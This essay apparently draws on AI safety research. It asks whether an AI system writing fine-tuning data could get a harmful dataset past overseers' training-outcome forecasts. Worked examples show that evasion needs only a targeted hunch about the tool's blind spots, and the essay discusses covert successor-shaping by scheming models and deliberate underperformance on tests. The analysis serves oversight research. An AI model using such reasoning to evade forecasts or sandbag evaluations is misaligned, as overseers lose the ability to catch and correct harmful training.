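# Must a model out-predict its overseers' tools to evade forecasts of training outcomes?

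## Forecasting a training run from its data, and what it means to evade the forecast

A training-outcome forecast is a prediction, made before a training run, of how the trained model will behave. Engineers have long forecast how capable a model will be. Forecasting whether training data will give a model an unwanted trait, such as a habit of deceiving users, is newer and less settled, and it is harder when the data come from another AI system.

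Suppose a company wants to turn its general-purpose language model into an assistant that answers questions about car maintenance. It asks a second AI system to write 1,000 customer questions with answers, and engineers will train the model on them. The system that writes or selects the data is the *designer*, and the model that the training will produce is the *successor*. The *overseers* are the people, with their tools, who decide whether the training run may go ahead. They can read all 1,000 pairs, but they cannot question the successor, because it does not exist yet. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, think this situation matters most for automated AI research, where AI systems run their own fine-tuning experiments and no human is there to catch a bad model afterwards.

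The training at issue is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a small dataset, starting from a model that can already write and converse. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how probable each possible next word is. Training goes through examples and adjusts the weights slightly to make the example answers more probable. Chen and colleagues used a typical recipe for the openly available models they trained. They made three passes over 1,000 examples, 32 at a time, which comes to fewer than a hundred updates. They used a method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

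The values at which the weights stand when training begins are the *initialization*. In a fine-tune these are mostly the weights of the existing model, plus random values for whatever the engineers have added. The same data can therefore do different things to different starting models, and even with one starting model there is some luck involved. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that one dataset can lead to different trained models depending on the random starting values and the order of the examples. If *f* is the result of a run and *f̂* the forecast, the expected squared error splits in two:

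E[(*f̂* − *f*)²] = (*f̂* − E[*f*])² + Var(*f*)

A better tool can reduce the first term of the sum, which is the forecaster's error about the average result. The variance is the scatter between repeats of the same run, so no forecast from the data can remove it. It sets the same minimum error for the overseers and for a designer that does not control the random numbers.

### Why reading the data does not settle the matter

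The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it with training data other than code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Models fine-tuned on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, which the researchers defined as showing an intent to harm or control people, or promoting illegal or unethical acts. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice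 listed robbing a bank first. Models fine-tuned on the correct answers did not become broadly misaligned.

A mechanic who read that dataset would notice the wrong advice, at least where the errors were plain, and would expect a model that gives bad advice about cars. Nothing in the dataset suggests bank robbery. How obvious the errors are is also a poor guide, since the subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage on average than the obviously wrong ones. *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, in a 2025 summary of the original experiments, notes that insecure code did not produce the effect when the dataset framed it as educational. So a reviewer could identify every flaw in the code and still predict the wrong outcome.

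Forecasters also have no agreed theory to rely on. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly available models on thirteen datasets, and they describe the cause of misalignment after fine-tuning as contested. Some researchers think fine-tuning strengthens a villainous persona already latent in the model, others emphasize the intent that the data imply, and others focus on the training process itself. These accounts make competing predictions, but nobody has yet been able to compare them directly because each rests on different models and data.

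Overseers cannot guarantee that a dataset is safe by refusing examples with errors, because a set of individually appropriate examples can still cause misalignment. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write fine-tuning sets in which every answer was appropriate in its context, and discarded the few that an AI judge flagged as objectionable. Models trained on these sets applied the learned behavior in settings where it was wrong. On questions about gender equality, four small models gave misaligned answers 0.6–3.4% of the time before training and 29.2–51.1% after it. The researchers built the sets to show that the effect is possible, and wrote the test questions to resemble the training examples, so the figures do not measure how often ordinary data would do this.

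Checking examples one by one shows whether each answer is acceptable, but a forecast has to predict what a particular model will become after training on those examples.

### Three ways to forecast the outcome

The most direct method is a *proxy run*, which means training a small model on the data and looking at the result. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) describes the usual procedure as training small models with and without some change in the data, then extrapolating the difference to the large one. According to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), data teams at frontier companies routinely do this to choose data for pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, because a full-sized run on every candidate would cost too much. In the car-maintenance case, the overseers could fine-tune a much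 smaller model on the 1,000 pairs and ask it the questions they would like to ask the successor. They wouldn't need to understand why the data have their effect, but the small model would have to react as the large one would, which it often but not always does. Both studies judged models mainly by how well they predict text and do on standard tests, so it is a further assumption that misbehavior carries over from small to large in the same way.

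*Data attribution* estimates how a model's outputs would change if someone added or removed particular training examples. Ilyas and Engstrom describe machine learning as three steps (choose the data, train, evaluate) and attribution as the search for a function that maps the choice of data directly to the evaluation result. In a simple version, each example *i* gets a score τᵢ for some behavior, and the forecast for a dataset is the sum of its examples' scores. Overseers could use these scores to reject a dataset or remove its worst examples. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, applied attribution to emergent misalignment. A model trained on bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Retraining without the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this to about 40%, and retraining without the least influential fifth raised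 it to almost 55%. But they computed the scores from a model that had already become misaligned through this training. Before a run, overseers would have to use scores from another model, and Paulo and colleagues found that scores transfer only partly between models.

The third method is a forecaster that reads the data. Chen and colleagues give it a target model, a dataset and a failure mode such as flattery or deception. It returns the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure more common by an amount that is statistically significant and larger than the drift harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. The forecaster may be a language model that answers directly, or one whose ratings feed a small statistical formula. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, instead use the starting model's internals. They average its internal responses to the training examples,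 add that average to its processing of test questions, and measure how the answers shift. In one test with innocuous-looking data, the share of answers naming the panda rose from 13.4% to 30.0% after training. The method had forecast 25.8%, while keyword searches and an AI judge found nothing in the same data. In a parallel test with New York, the method predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the share fell to 3.4% after training. The researchers also chose the strength of the added signal by taking the best result over a range, whereas overseers would have to choose it before knowing the training outcome.

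### Scoring a forecaster

Overseers must accept or reject each dataset, so they set a threshold and reject any dataset whose forecast probability of producing the unwanted trait is above it. They can err by accepting a dataset that would produce the trait (a *missed case*) or by rejecting a harmless one (a *false alarm*). Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms.

Take five invented datasets, of which two would produce the trait.

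| Dataset | Would training produce the trait? | Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| B | yes | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| C | no | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| D | no | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| E | no | 0.1 | 0.01 |

AUROC is the chance that the forecaster ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. This example has six pairs of one harmful and one harmless dataset. The forecaster ranks every pair correctly except B and C, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

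Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful datasets caught and the share of harmless ones cleared, depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the overseers reject only A. They catch half of the harmful datasets and clear all of the harmless ones, so balanced accuracy is 75%. At 0.25, they reject A, B and C, which catches both harmful datasets but also rejects one harmless one, and balanced accuracy rises to 83%. Plain accuracy is 80% at both thresholds, which is one reason to distrust it. A more serious reason is that a forecaster that never objects to anything can score well on it. In the test set of Chen and colleagues, only about 22% of cases turned out harmful, so a forecaster that always answered "no" would have been right about 78% of the time. They therefore measured accuracy on a resampled set, half harmful and half harmless, where the same forecaster would score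 50%.

The Brier score is the mean of the squared errors in the last column, 0.148 in this example. Lower is better, and a forecaster that always predicted 0.5 would score 0.25. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the probabilities and not just their order, so it penalizes confident mistakes. Dataset B accounts for about two thirds of the total error.

All these measures are averages over a collection of datasets. An overseer who knew only that the tool had an AUROC of 0.83 would not know that B was the one it got wrong, and B is the dataset that matters to a designer with something to hide.

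### What counts as evasion

A designer *evades* a forecast when it gets a missed case approved. This means that the overseers let the run go ahead because the forecast fell below their threshold, but training the successor on that dataset would produce the unwanted trait. Since repeated runs differ, "would produce" is best taken to mean that the trait would appear in most repeats. Whether a designer evades a forecast depends on the forecasting tool, the threshold, the training recipe and the starting weights. With different starting weights, the same 1,000 pairs may be harmless and so no longer be a missed case.

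The definition leaves out the designer's intent. Evasion is deliberate when the designer picks the dataset because it expects the trait to appear and the forecast to miss it. It is accidental when the designer has no such aim, as when it writes slightly wrong advice about brakes out of ignorance and the forecast predicts no harm. Accidental evasion takes no skill at prediction, and it may not need an AI designer either, since Bakman and colleagues found their effect in Dolly, a public training dataset from 2023. The successor is just as bad in both cases, but accidental evasion should happen about as often as the tool errs on ordinary data, while a designer that could recognize the tool's mistakes in advance could submit only datasets the tool gets wrong.

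Evading a forecast also differs from passing an audit of the finished model. An audit tests the trained successor with questions and tasks, and may catch what the forecast missed. Chen and colleagues present forecasting as a complement to such audits, because an audit comes only after the misaligned model exists, and repeated rounds of safety training afterwards may teach a model to hide its faults. Audits can also miss faults. The models that Bakman and colleagues trained did badly on gender equality but gave misaligned answers at most 2% of the time on a standard set of questions for emergent misalignment. A designer that wanted its trait to survive into use would have to get past both checks, but only the forecast before training is at issue here.

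The question is whether a designer that set out to evade a forecast would have to *out-predict* the overseers, that is, to forecast training outcomes more accurately than their tools over the whole range of datasets. The answer matters because developers can measure forecasting skill by asking a model to predict the effects of datasets whose effects they already know, then computing its AUROC or Brier score. If evasion requires superior prediction, overseers could rely on their tool only while the designer scored clearly below it. If a designer can evade the forecast with worse predictions overall, a low score is no reason to approve its data.

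## The argument that evasion requires better prediction

There is a simple argument that the designer would have to out-predict the tool. Let *f*(*D*) be whether training the successor on a dataset *D* produces the trait in most repeats of the run, and let *g*(*D*) be the tool's forecast, which either flags the dataset or clears it.

1. To evade the forecast deliberately, the designer needs a dataset *D* such that *f*(*D*) has the trait and *g*(*D*) clears it.
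2. Nobody can recognize such a dataset by looking at it.
3. The designer must therefore predict *f*(*D*).
4. It must also predict *g*(*D*), since otherwise it might submit a harmful dataset that the tool flags.
5. A designer that can predict both is a better forecaster of training outcomes than the tool.

The first four claims are roughly right, although each requires less of the designer than it seems to. The fifth does not follow from them, because a designer can have some idea of where the tool goes wrong and still be much worse than the tool at predicting everything else.

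### What the designer has to know

Deliberate evasion requires a missed case by definition, so the first claim is only interesting if there are missed cases to find. The best forecaster that Chen and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy of 69.7%, which allows for many such cases. But a designer's data must at least look like a reasonable attempt at its assigned job, such as writing 1,000 questions and answers about car maintenance, and the tool may happen to be right about every dataset that meets this requirement.

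Overseers can also approve a missed case that nobody was looking for. A post on alignment drift from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, sketches how such accidents could add up. In its scenario, AI agents drift at random and developers remove those they find misaligned. Agents whose misalignment developers cannot detect stay, so undetectable misalignment becomes more common over time. The five-step argument covers only a designer that picks its dataset on purpose, so even if it were sound, it would give no protection against accidents.

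Reading a dataset may help someone recognize a missed case, though it doesn't settle what training will do. Chen and colleagues' best forecaster relies on a language model that reads the dataset, and it does much better than chance, even though the researchers built the datasets meant to cause failures from examples that got past a safety monitor. This helps the designer less than it might seem, because the tool can read the data too. A missed case is a dataset that misleads the tool, so it will probably also mislead a designer that reads data in the same way.

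However, the designer also writes the data. An agent can know things about its own output that even a smarter overseer cannot work out, as jessicat explained in *Informed oversight* (2016). Suppose the agent solves a Sudoku and reveals part of its solution, and the overseer must judge whether that part belongs to any full solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds won't match that part, so it cannot tell. Another of jessicat's examples uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The agent can apply the function to a special kind of number, and the overseer cannot tell from the result whether the starting number was special.

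Training data differ from these examples in a way that favors the overseers. The agent that computes a one-way function knows what it put in, and that is the very thing the overseer wants to know. A designer knows why it wrote each example, but the overseers want to know what the examples will do, and that depends on the successor's weights and on the training run. Writing the data does not reveal it. (An AI system's traits can sometimes pass into data it writes without any plan, but then the designer hasn't predicted anything either.)

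So the designer does have to predict *f*(*D*), unless it can run experiments instead, but it needs much less than a general ability to forecast. It has to estimate how likely one trait is to appear, and only for the datasets it is considering submitting. If it wants a successor that hides mistakes, for example, it can be very bad at predicting flattery. How sure it has to be depends on what would happen if it failed. A designer that expects the overseers to shut it down after one rejection needs to be much surer than one that expects them to ask for a new draft.

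The designer could also try to evade the tool without predicting *g*(*D*), by submitting a dataset that it expects to produce the trait and hoping that the tool misses it. If it does try to predict *g*(*D*), that is probably easier than predicting the outcome of training. The outcome of a training run depends partly on luck and is expensive to find out, whereas overseers use a forecasting tool because it is cheaper than training the successor. If the tool is a language model that reads the data, the designer may be a similar model that would interpret the data in a similar way. The designer also only needs to predict which side of the threshold the forecast will fall on.

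### Knowing where the tool is wrong

In an invented collection of 1,000 datasets, 200 would produce the trait. The tool flags 140 of these and misses 60, and it wrongly flags 80 of the 800 harmless ones. It therefore catches 70% of the harmful datasets and clears 90% of the harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 80%, which is higher than that of any forecaster Chen and colleagues tested.

The designer has only a hunch that certain datasets would work. They have this hunch about 30 of the 60 missed cases and 47 (5%) of the other 940 datasets. If those 47 fall evenly across the other groups, the numbers are as follows.

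| Group | Datasets | Hunch fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, tool flags it | 140 | 7 |
| Harmful, tool clears it (missed case) | 60 | 30 |
| Harmless, tool flags it (false alarm) | 80 | 4 |
| Harmless, tool clears it | 720 | 36 |
| All | 1,000 | 77 |

This designer forecasts training outcomes poorly. Its hunch flags 37 of the 200 harmful datasets (18.5%) and correctly leaves 760 of the 800 harmless ones unflagged (95%), so its balanced accuracy is about 57%. The tool forecasts much better across the whole collection. But when the designer submits a dataset that its hunch flags, it evades the tool's forecast 39% of the time (30 of 77), compared with 6% for a dataset picked at random.

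It helps to compare this designer with others that face the same tool.

| What the designer knows | Balanced accuracy as a forecaster | Its pick evades | The tool flags its pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 6% | 22% |
| What the tool will forecast, and nothing else | 80% | 8% | 0% |
| The hunch | 57% | 39% | 14% |
| What every dataset does, but nothing about the tool | 100% | 30% | 70% |
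| What every dataset does and what the tool will forecast | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A designer with its own copy of the tool forecasts exactly as well as the overseers do. It gains almost nothing from this, because it can only pick at random from the 780 datasets that the tool clears, and 720 of them are harmless. A designer that knew the effect of every dataset would out-predict the tool as much as possible. But if it knew nothing about the tool, it would evade the forecast less often than the designer with the hunch, because the tool would flag most of its picks. So out-predicting the tool isn't necessary for deliberate evasion, and it doesn't make evasion reliable.

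The last column shows that the tool flags picks based on the hunch less often than random ones. Of the 47 picks that fail to evade, 36 are harmless datasets that the overseers rightly approve. A history of few rejections would therefore give overseers no evidence that the designer wasn't trying to evade the tool's forecasts.

In general, let *m* be the share of all datasets that are missed cases, *s* the rate at which the hunch fires on missed cases, and *q* the rate at which it fires on everything else. Then

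P(evasion | hunch fires) = *ms* / (*ms* + (1 − *m*)*q*)

The designer's overall accuracy does not appear in this formula. Apart from *m*, only the ratio of *s* to *q* matters, and the example's ratio of 10 represents a strong hunch. If the hunch fired on only 10% of the missed cases, the ratio would be 2 and the designer would succeed 11% of the time instead of 39%. The tool's accuracy still matters because it affects *m*. If the tool missed 10 harmful datasets instead of 60, the original hunch would succeed only about 9% of the time. A better tool protects the overseers by leaving fewer missed cases to find, whether or not the designer could predict more accurately than the tool.

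A designer wouldn't even need to reach a minimum score. Suppose the hunch picked the same 30 missed cases, none of the harmful datasets that the tool flags, and 120 of the 800 harmless ones. It would pick 15% of the harmful datasets and 15% of the harmless ones, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. Its picks would still evade the forecast 20% of the time (30 of 150), more than three times as often as random picks.

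Overseers need something closer to a condition that jessicat gives for a related problem, in which an overseer rewards an agent according to how good its output seems. For this to work, the overseer's estimate must be *efficient* relative to the agent, which means roughly that the agent cannot predict in which direction the estimate will be wrong. An overseer can be smarter than the agent and still fail this condition, because the agent may have had thoughts that the overseer did not. For a training-outcome forecast to meet the condition, the designer must be unable to tell which of the datasets that the tool clears are missed cases.

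A weaker version of the fifth claim still holds. To do better than chance among the datasets that the tool clears, the designer must know something about them that the tool does not. In the example, the tool gives all 780 cleared datasets the same answer, so its balanced accuracy on them is 50%. The hunch flags 30 of the 60 harmful ones and 36 of the 720 harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 72.5%. This suggests that scoring the designer's forecasts only on datasets that the tool clears would be a better test than comparing overall scores. The test would be harder to run, because the overseers would already need to have found enough harmful datasets that the tool missed. A designer with something to hide could also do badly on purpose.

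### Where such a hunch could come from

The example shows that a designer could evade a forecast without out-predicting the tool. It doesn't show that any model has a hunch like this, and it is not obvious how a model would get one. Someone who can tell when the weather forecast will be wrong has usually watched a lot of forecasts fail. In the basic case the designer has watched none, because it does not learn which datasets the tool cleared and never interacts with the successor. Without experiments or repeated submissions, the hunch has to come from what the designer already knows.

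A model could learn some of this from published research. Researchers usually report what they have tested their tools on. Chen and colleagues, for example, state that their evidence covers only fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples, and they leave larger datasets, disguised data and other kinds of training to future work. A model that had learned this from its training data would know where the tool is unproven, but not necessarily where it is wrong. On unfamiliar data, a tool may raise false alarms as easily as it misses harmful cases. Overseers can also read the same papers and be more careful when they use a tool on data it wasn't tested on.

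Another possible source is the designer's knowledge of itself. The successor may start from the designer's own weights or very similar ones, and Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that a model has privileged knowledge of how training would change it. When they asked models to forecast their own training outcomes, the answers ranked cases slightly worse than chance. This is evidence that models lack a general ability to forecast their own training, but weaker evidence that they lack useful hunches about the cases another tool would miss, since the score averages over the whole test set.

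Me-too errors are likely because the designer and the tool have learned from much the same material. If both are language models trained on the same research, they will probably share many mistaken expectations. The designer will then rate a missed case as no more promising than the tool rates it dangerous, which lowers *s* toward *q*. This overlap is a better reason than the designer's overall score to doubt that the designer has a useful hunch, but its strength depends on how similar the two are, which overseers would have to check for each designer and tool.

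### The argument from successor alignment

A related debate offers another reason to doubt that the designer could predict what its data will do. In *Successor alignment*, elifland and niplav define the successor alignment problem as the problem AIs must solve to build more capable successors aligned to themselves. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers a misaligned AI that acts strategically but is too weak to have a real chance of taking power. More capable models will soon replace it, so it can have lasting influence only if its successors further its goals.

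The authors doubt that such an AI could do this by shaping its successor's training. The company that built the AI tried to align it and failed, and there is little reason to expect the AI to do better with the next model when it has to work covertly and with scarcer feedback. The company can compare versions and discuss openly what went wrong, but the AI can do little of this without giving itself away. The AI may also not have had time to work out its own values, in which case it doesn't know what to aim for. It could try to make the successor loyal to it, whatever its own values turn out to be, but the authors think this might be hard to do covertly. They add that the AI's prospects depend on how large a part it plays in the training, which could range from scoring the successor's answers to running the whole process, with only writing data somewhere in between.

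Human values are complicated and hard to write down, but the *objective function* that scored an AI's behavior in training is code that the AI could reuse to train its successor. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this would not pass on the AI's values because of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns to pursue something that went along with reward in training but is not the same thing. In one experiment he describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were always more chests than keys in training, and the AI learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

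Salib then imagines an AI that was rewarded for making paper clips and came to value bending metal. It trains a more capable successor with the same objective function, but the successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor does better on the objective, but the first AI has failed to pass on its own values. To do that, it would have to locate those values among billions of parameters, which human researchers cannot do either. Salib concludes that aligning one AI to another is roughly as hard as aligning an AI to humans. He also thinks that most AIs able to improve themselves would see the danger and hold back. A designer that knew how badly it predicted training outcomes might likewise decide that tampering with its successor was too risky.

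This is a good reason to expect the designer to be bad at predicting *f*(*D*), but it gives no reason to think that the designer must out-predict the tool. The argument compares the designer with the people who trained it, not with the tool, and those people may have had a better or worse tool than the overseers have now.

The argument also applies best to a designer that wants a successor with all of its own values. A designer that wants a single unwanted trait has an easier task, because there are many ways to spoil a model and far fewer to get its values exactly right. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues made models broadly misaligned by training them on wrong answers about everyday subjects, without having solved the alignment problem. So a company's failure to give a model good values is weak evidence about whether the model could give its successor a particular bad habit.

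Other replies question whether an AI would find alignment as hard as its makers did. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that AI systems could do far more research in a few months than the whole field has done so far. They could also proceed in small steps, starting with a successor only slightly more capable than themselves, perhaps built with the same recipe that humans had used on them. The essay is about whether AI systems could safely align more capable ones, and it reasons that if alignment was easy for humans, it might be easy for AI too. Here the humans have failed, so there is less reason to expect the AI to succeed. An AI might also rely on copies of itself to supervise the work, whereas human developers have to supervise models that they do not fully trust. But a large research project run by many copies would be difficult to hide, and a designer that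 only writes a dataset has no such project.

I find the reply based on the designer's own history the hardest to dismiss on purely logical grounds. The designer exists, so there is already one working example of a training process that produces its values. The designer may not need to understand why that process worked if something similar would work again. The company had no such example when it tried to produce the values it wanted.

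The strength of the example depends on how reliably training leads to the same result. Suppose a training recipe produces one particular goal in 60% of runs and each of 40 other goals in 1%. A successor trained in the same way would have a 60% chance of sharing its predecessor's goal if that goal were the common one, but only a 1% chance if it were one of the rare ones. A single run does not reveal which kind of goal it has produced. Redwood Research treats the possibility that successive models share a goal separately, calling it *convergence*, and gives further reasons for caution. Similar training would not help an AI with selfish preferences, because a successor that is selfish in the same way would care about itself and not its predecessor. Developers could also make a shared goal less likely by changing major elements of the training, including the data, from one model to the next.

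Convergence would also require no skill from the designer. If the company's usual recipe tends to produce the trait, the successor will acquire it even when the designer does its job honestly. Being able to count on this would not let an AI give its successor whatever goal it chooses.

Still, the example could give a designer some of the information needed for a hunch. If the designer is misaligned and the overseers' tool cleared the data that made it so, the tool missed a case. The designer may be able to know this when the overseers can't, even if it isn't good at forecasting in general. But it would have to be right about its own values and know what data produced them, and the tool and the successor's starting weights would have to be similar enough for the same data to work again. Even then, it would know about only one of the tool's errors and would have to guess which other datasets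 share it.

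## How far small test runs and data attribution can be trusted

The more often the overseers' tools are wrong, the more missed cases a designer can find. Most of what researchers know about the accuracy of proxy runs and data attribution comes from work on getting a better model out of a fixed budget. That work therefore usually measures test scores and *loss* (how badly a model predicts text) rather than dispositions such as dishonesty. Nobody chose the data in these experiments to mislead a forecaster, so the results probably show the tools at their best.

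### Trying the data on a small model

For the car-maintenance assistant, the overseers would first pick a small model, preferably one closely related to the model they mean to train. They would fine-tune one copy on the designer's 1,000 pairs and another on a comparison set they trust, such as 1,000 pairs written by mechanics. They would repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds to see how much the results vary when nothing else changes. Then they would ask every copy the same test questions.

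Suppose the copies trained on the designer's data recommend something dangerous 4% of the time and the others 1% of the time. The overseers still have to work out what this three-point difference in the small model means for the successor. They can only learn that from past cases where someone trained both a small and a large model on the same data.

Khaddaj and colleagues pretrained language models with between 40 million and 760 million parameters (weights) on ten text collections. Six collections came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and automatic data-selection methods assembled the other four. They measured each model's loss on six test sets. On most test sets, the collections that gave the 57-million-parameter models higher losses also tended to give the 760-million-parameter models higher losses. The smaller models needed 175 times less compute because they had about 13 times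 fewer parameters and trained on about 13 times less text.

The smallest models, which used 370 times less compute than the largest, were still good proxies on four of the test sets but poor ones on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. A proxy can therefore be reliable for one kind of behavior but not another, so overseers who had checked theirs on flattery would still have to check it on deception.

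A proxy can also be informative about a task it cannot do. On two multiple-choice tests, some small models did no better than guessing, yet their losses tracked those of the large model. Loss depends on how probable the model makes the right answer, and that can change well before the model starts choosing it. The same might be true of misbehavior. A small model might never recommend driving on worn brakes, even though training had made that answer ten times more probable. Overseers who only counted bad answers would miss the change, so they should probably measure the probabilities too.

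### Why the learning rate matters

In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang and colleagues got less reassuring results from more than 20,000 training runs. They compared 23 recipes for pretraining data, which differed in their mix of sources, how strictly they filtered out poor text and how they removed duplicates. They ranked the recipes by the loss of small proxy models, and again by the loss of larger models with up to a billion parameters. They tuned the larger models' training settings separately for each recipe, as a company would before an expensive run.

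With the usual settings for the proxies, the rank correlation between the two lists was below 0.75. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. If the losses are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.75 means that the proxy orders about 78% of recipe pairs correctly. When the researchers lowered the proxies' learning rate enough, the correlation rose above 0.92, a level at which about 88% of pairs are ordered correctly.

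The learning rate, *η*, sets how far each update moves the weights. Wang and colleagues explain its importance with the simplified case of a single update. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on the training data, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and let *v* be the same for the test data. The update moves the weights by −*ηg*, and the test loss changes by approximately

Δ ≈ −*η*(*v*·*g*) + ½*η*²(*g*ᵀ*Hg*)

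The first term measures alignment, or how far a step that helps on the training data also helps on the test data. The second depends on curvature, through the matrix *H*, which describes how the slope of the test loss changes as the weights move. The second term contains *η*², so it hardly matters at a very small learning rate.

For example, suppose dataset A has an alignment of 1 and a curvature of 10, while dataset B has an alignment of 0.8 and a curvature of 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A looks better because it lowers the test loss by 0.0095 and B lowers it by 0.0079. At 0.1, the ranking reverses, with A lowering the loss by 0.05 and B by 0.07. Wang and colleagues saw such a reversal when they trained a small model on a collection of web text and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original did better at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better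 at a slightly higher one.

Their remedy is to train proxies at a learning rate ten to a hundred times lower than usual. The rankings then depend mostly on alignment, which seems to change less with model size, and they agreed well with the rankings of fully tuned models. The researchers prove a version of this for a simplified network, but the evidence for language models is experimental.

It is less clear that overseers should copy the remedy. A data team wants to know which dataset would be best after tuning the settings for each one, whereas overseers want to predict a particular run at its actual learning rate, including the curvature effects that the proxy leaves out. If a trait appears only after the weights have moved a long way, a proxy whose weights barely move might not show it at all. Wang and colleagues also trained on each text only once, while fine-tuning often makes several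 passes over the same examples. They describe designing proxy runs for repeated data as a significant unsolved problem.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Khaddaj and colleagues compared whole sources of text, while many of the 23 recipes were variants of the same collection. Proxies are probably better at detecting large differences in outcome than small ones, so strong traits should be easier to detect. For example, training on wrong advice about cars made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and a small model trained on the same data might well show the effect if it is susceptible at all. A rare or narrow trait would be harder to distinguish from noise.

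### What data attribution calculates

A proxy run gives one result for a whole dataset. Attribution tries to work out what each example contributes. Give example *i* a weight *wᵢ*, which is 1 if the example is in the training set and 0 if it is not. Let *f*(*w*) be some output of the trained model, such as the probability of a particular bad answer. For datasets close to the full one, for which every weight is 1,

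*f*(*w*) ≈ *f*(1) + Σᵢ (*wᵢ* − 1) ∂*f*/∂*wᵢ*

The change in the output is roughly the sum of every example's contribution, which is the change in that example's weight times the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. Suppose the model trained on all 1,000 pairs gives a bad answer with a probability of 5%, and ten of the pairs each have a derivative of 0.002. Removing those ten changes each weight by −1, so the forecast probability is 0.05 − 10 × 0.002 = 0.03, or 3%.

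The formula assumes that the effects of individual examples add up, but sometimes they don't. If two pairs give the same bad advice, removing only one may change almost nothing, even though removing both changes a lot.

The derivatives are also hard to calculate, because giving one example slightly more weight changes the updates in which it appears, and these change the starting point of every later update. Older methods approximate these effects. MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, calculates them exactly by working backward through a finished training run. It starts with how the output depends on the final weights. Then, for each update from last to first, it calculates how the output depends on the weights before that update and how much each example contributed through the update. An example's derivative is the sum of its contributions.

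Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining the model without each subset, and computing the rank correlation between the actual and predicted losses. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, where earlier methods scored about 0.25. It scored 0.97 on a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, where earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's scores dropped when they removed as much as 20% of the data. Its derivatives describe the slope at the full dataset, and curvature matters more as the new dataset gets further from the full one.

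This accuracy takes a lot of compute. One pass backward through training gives the derivatives of a single output with respect to every example, and it uses three to five times as much compute as the training run itself. To study 500 test questions separately, overseers would need as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

Overseers can avoid most of this computation if they only need an average. The mean probability of a bad answer over 500 questions is a single number, so one backward pass is enough. But that number has to vary smoothly with the model's weights, as the probability of a given sentence does. An AI judge's verdict on whatever the model writes doesn't vary smoothly, so overseers would have to write down the bad answers in advance, and nobody checking a dataset about cars would think to include a plan to rob a bank. They could use a standard list of misaligned answers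 instead, but it would help only against traits that somebody had already thought of.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs less computation to study many outputs separately. Each backward pass handles a weighted mixture of outputs, and the method estimates the derivatives for every output from the results for a few well-chosen mixtures. Its scores for 500 outputs, with 1% of the training data removed, were as follows.

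| Method | Backward passes | Image classifier | Story-writing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, one output at a time | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| Chosen mixtures | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Chosen mixtures | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Random mixtures | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Overseers who used a tenth of the backward passes would get less than 40% of the exact method's score. That might be enough to choose which examples to read first, but it is a poor basis for approving a dataset. Using fewer passes also doesn't help with the single average, which already needed only one.

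### Whether attribution is a forecast

MAGIC's formula starts from *f*(1), the result of a completed run. If that run trained the successor on the designer's data, the successor already exists and the overseers can test it. They could still use attribution to find which examples caused a bad result, but it would be too late to forecast it.

Overseers can use attribution as a forecast when they predict one run from another. Suppose they reject the designer's first dataset after a trial run, and the designer sends back a version without ten of the 1,000 pairs. The derivatives from the trial run then give a prediction for the new version, and the change is small enough for the formula to be accurate. Predicting the effect of new examples is harder. In principle the overseers can treat them as examples that had a weight of zero in the earlier run, but Ilyas and Engstrom only tested removing data.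 Forecasting an entirely new dataset from a run that did not use it would mean raising all 1,000 weights from 0 to 1, a far larger change than the 20% at which MAGIC's accuracy was already falling.

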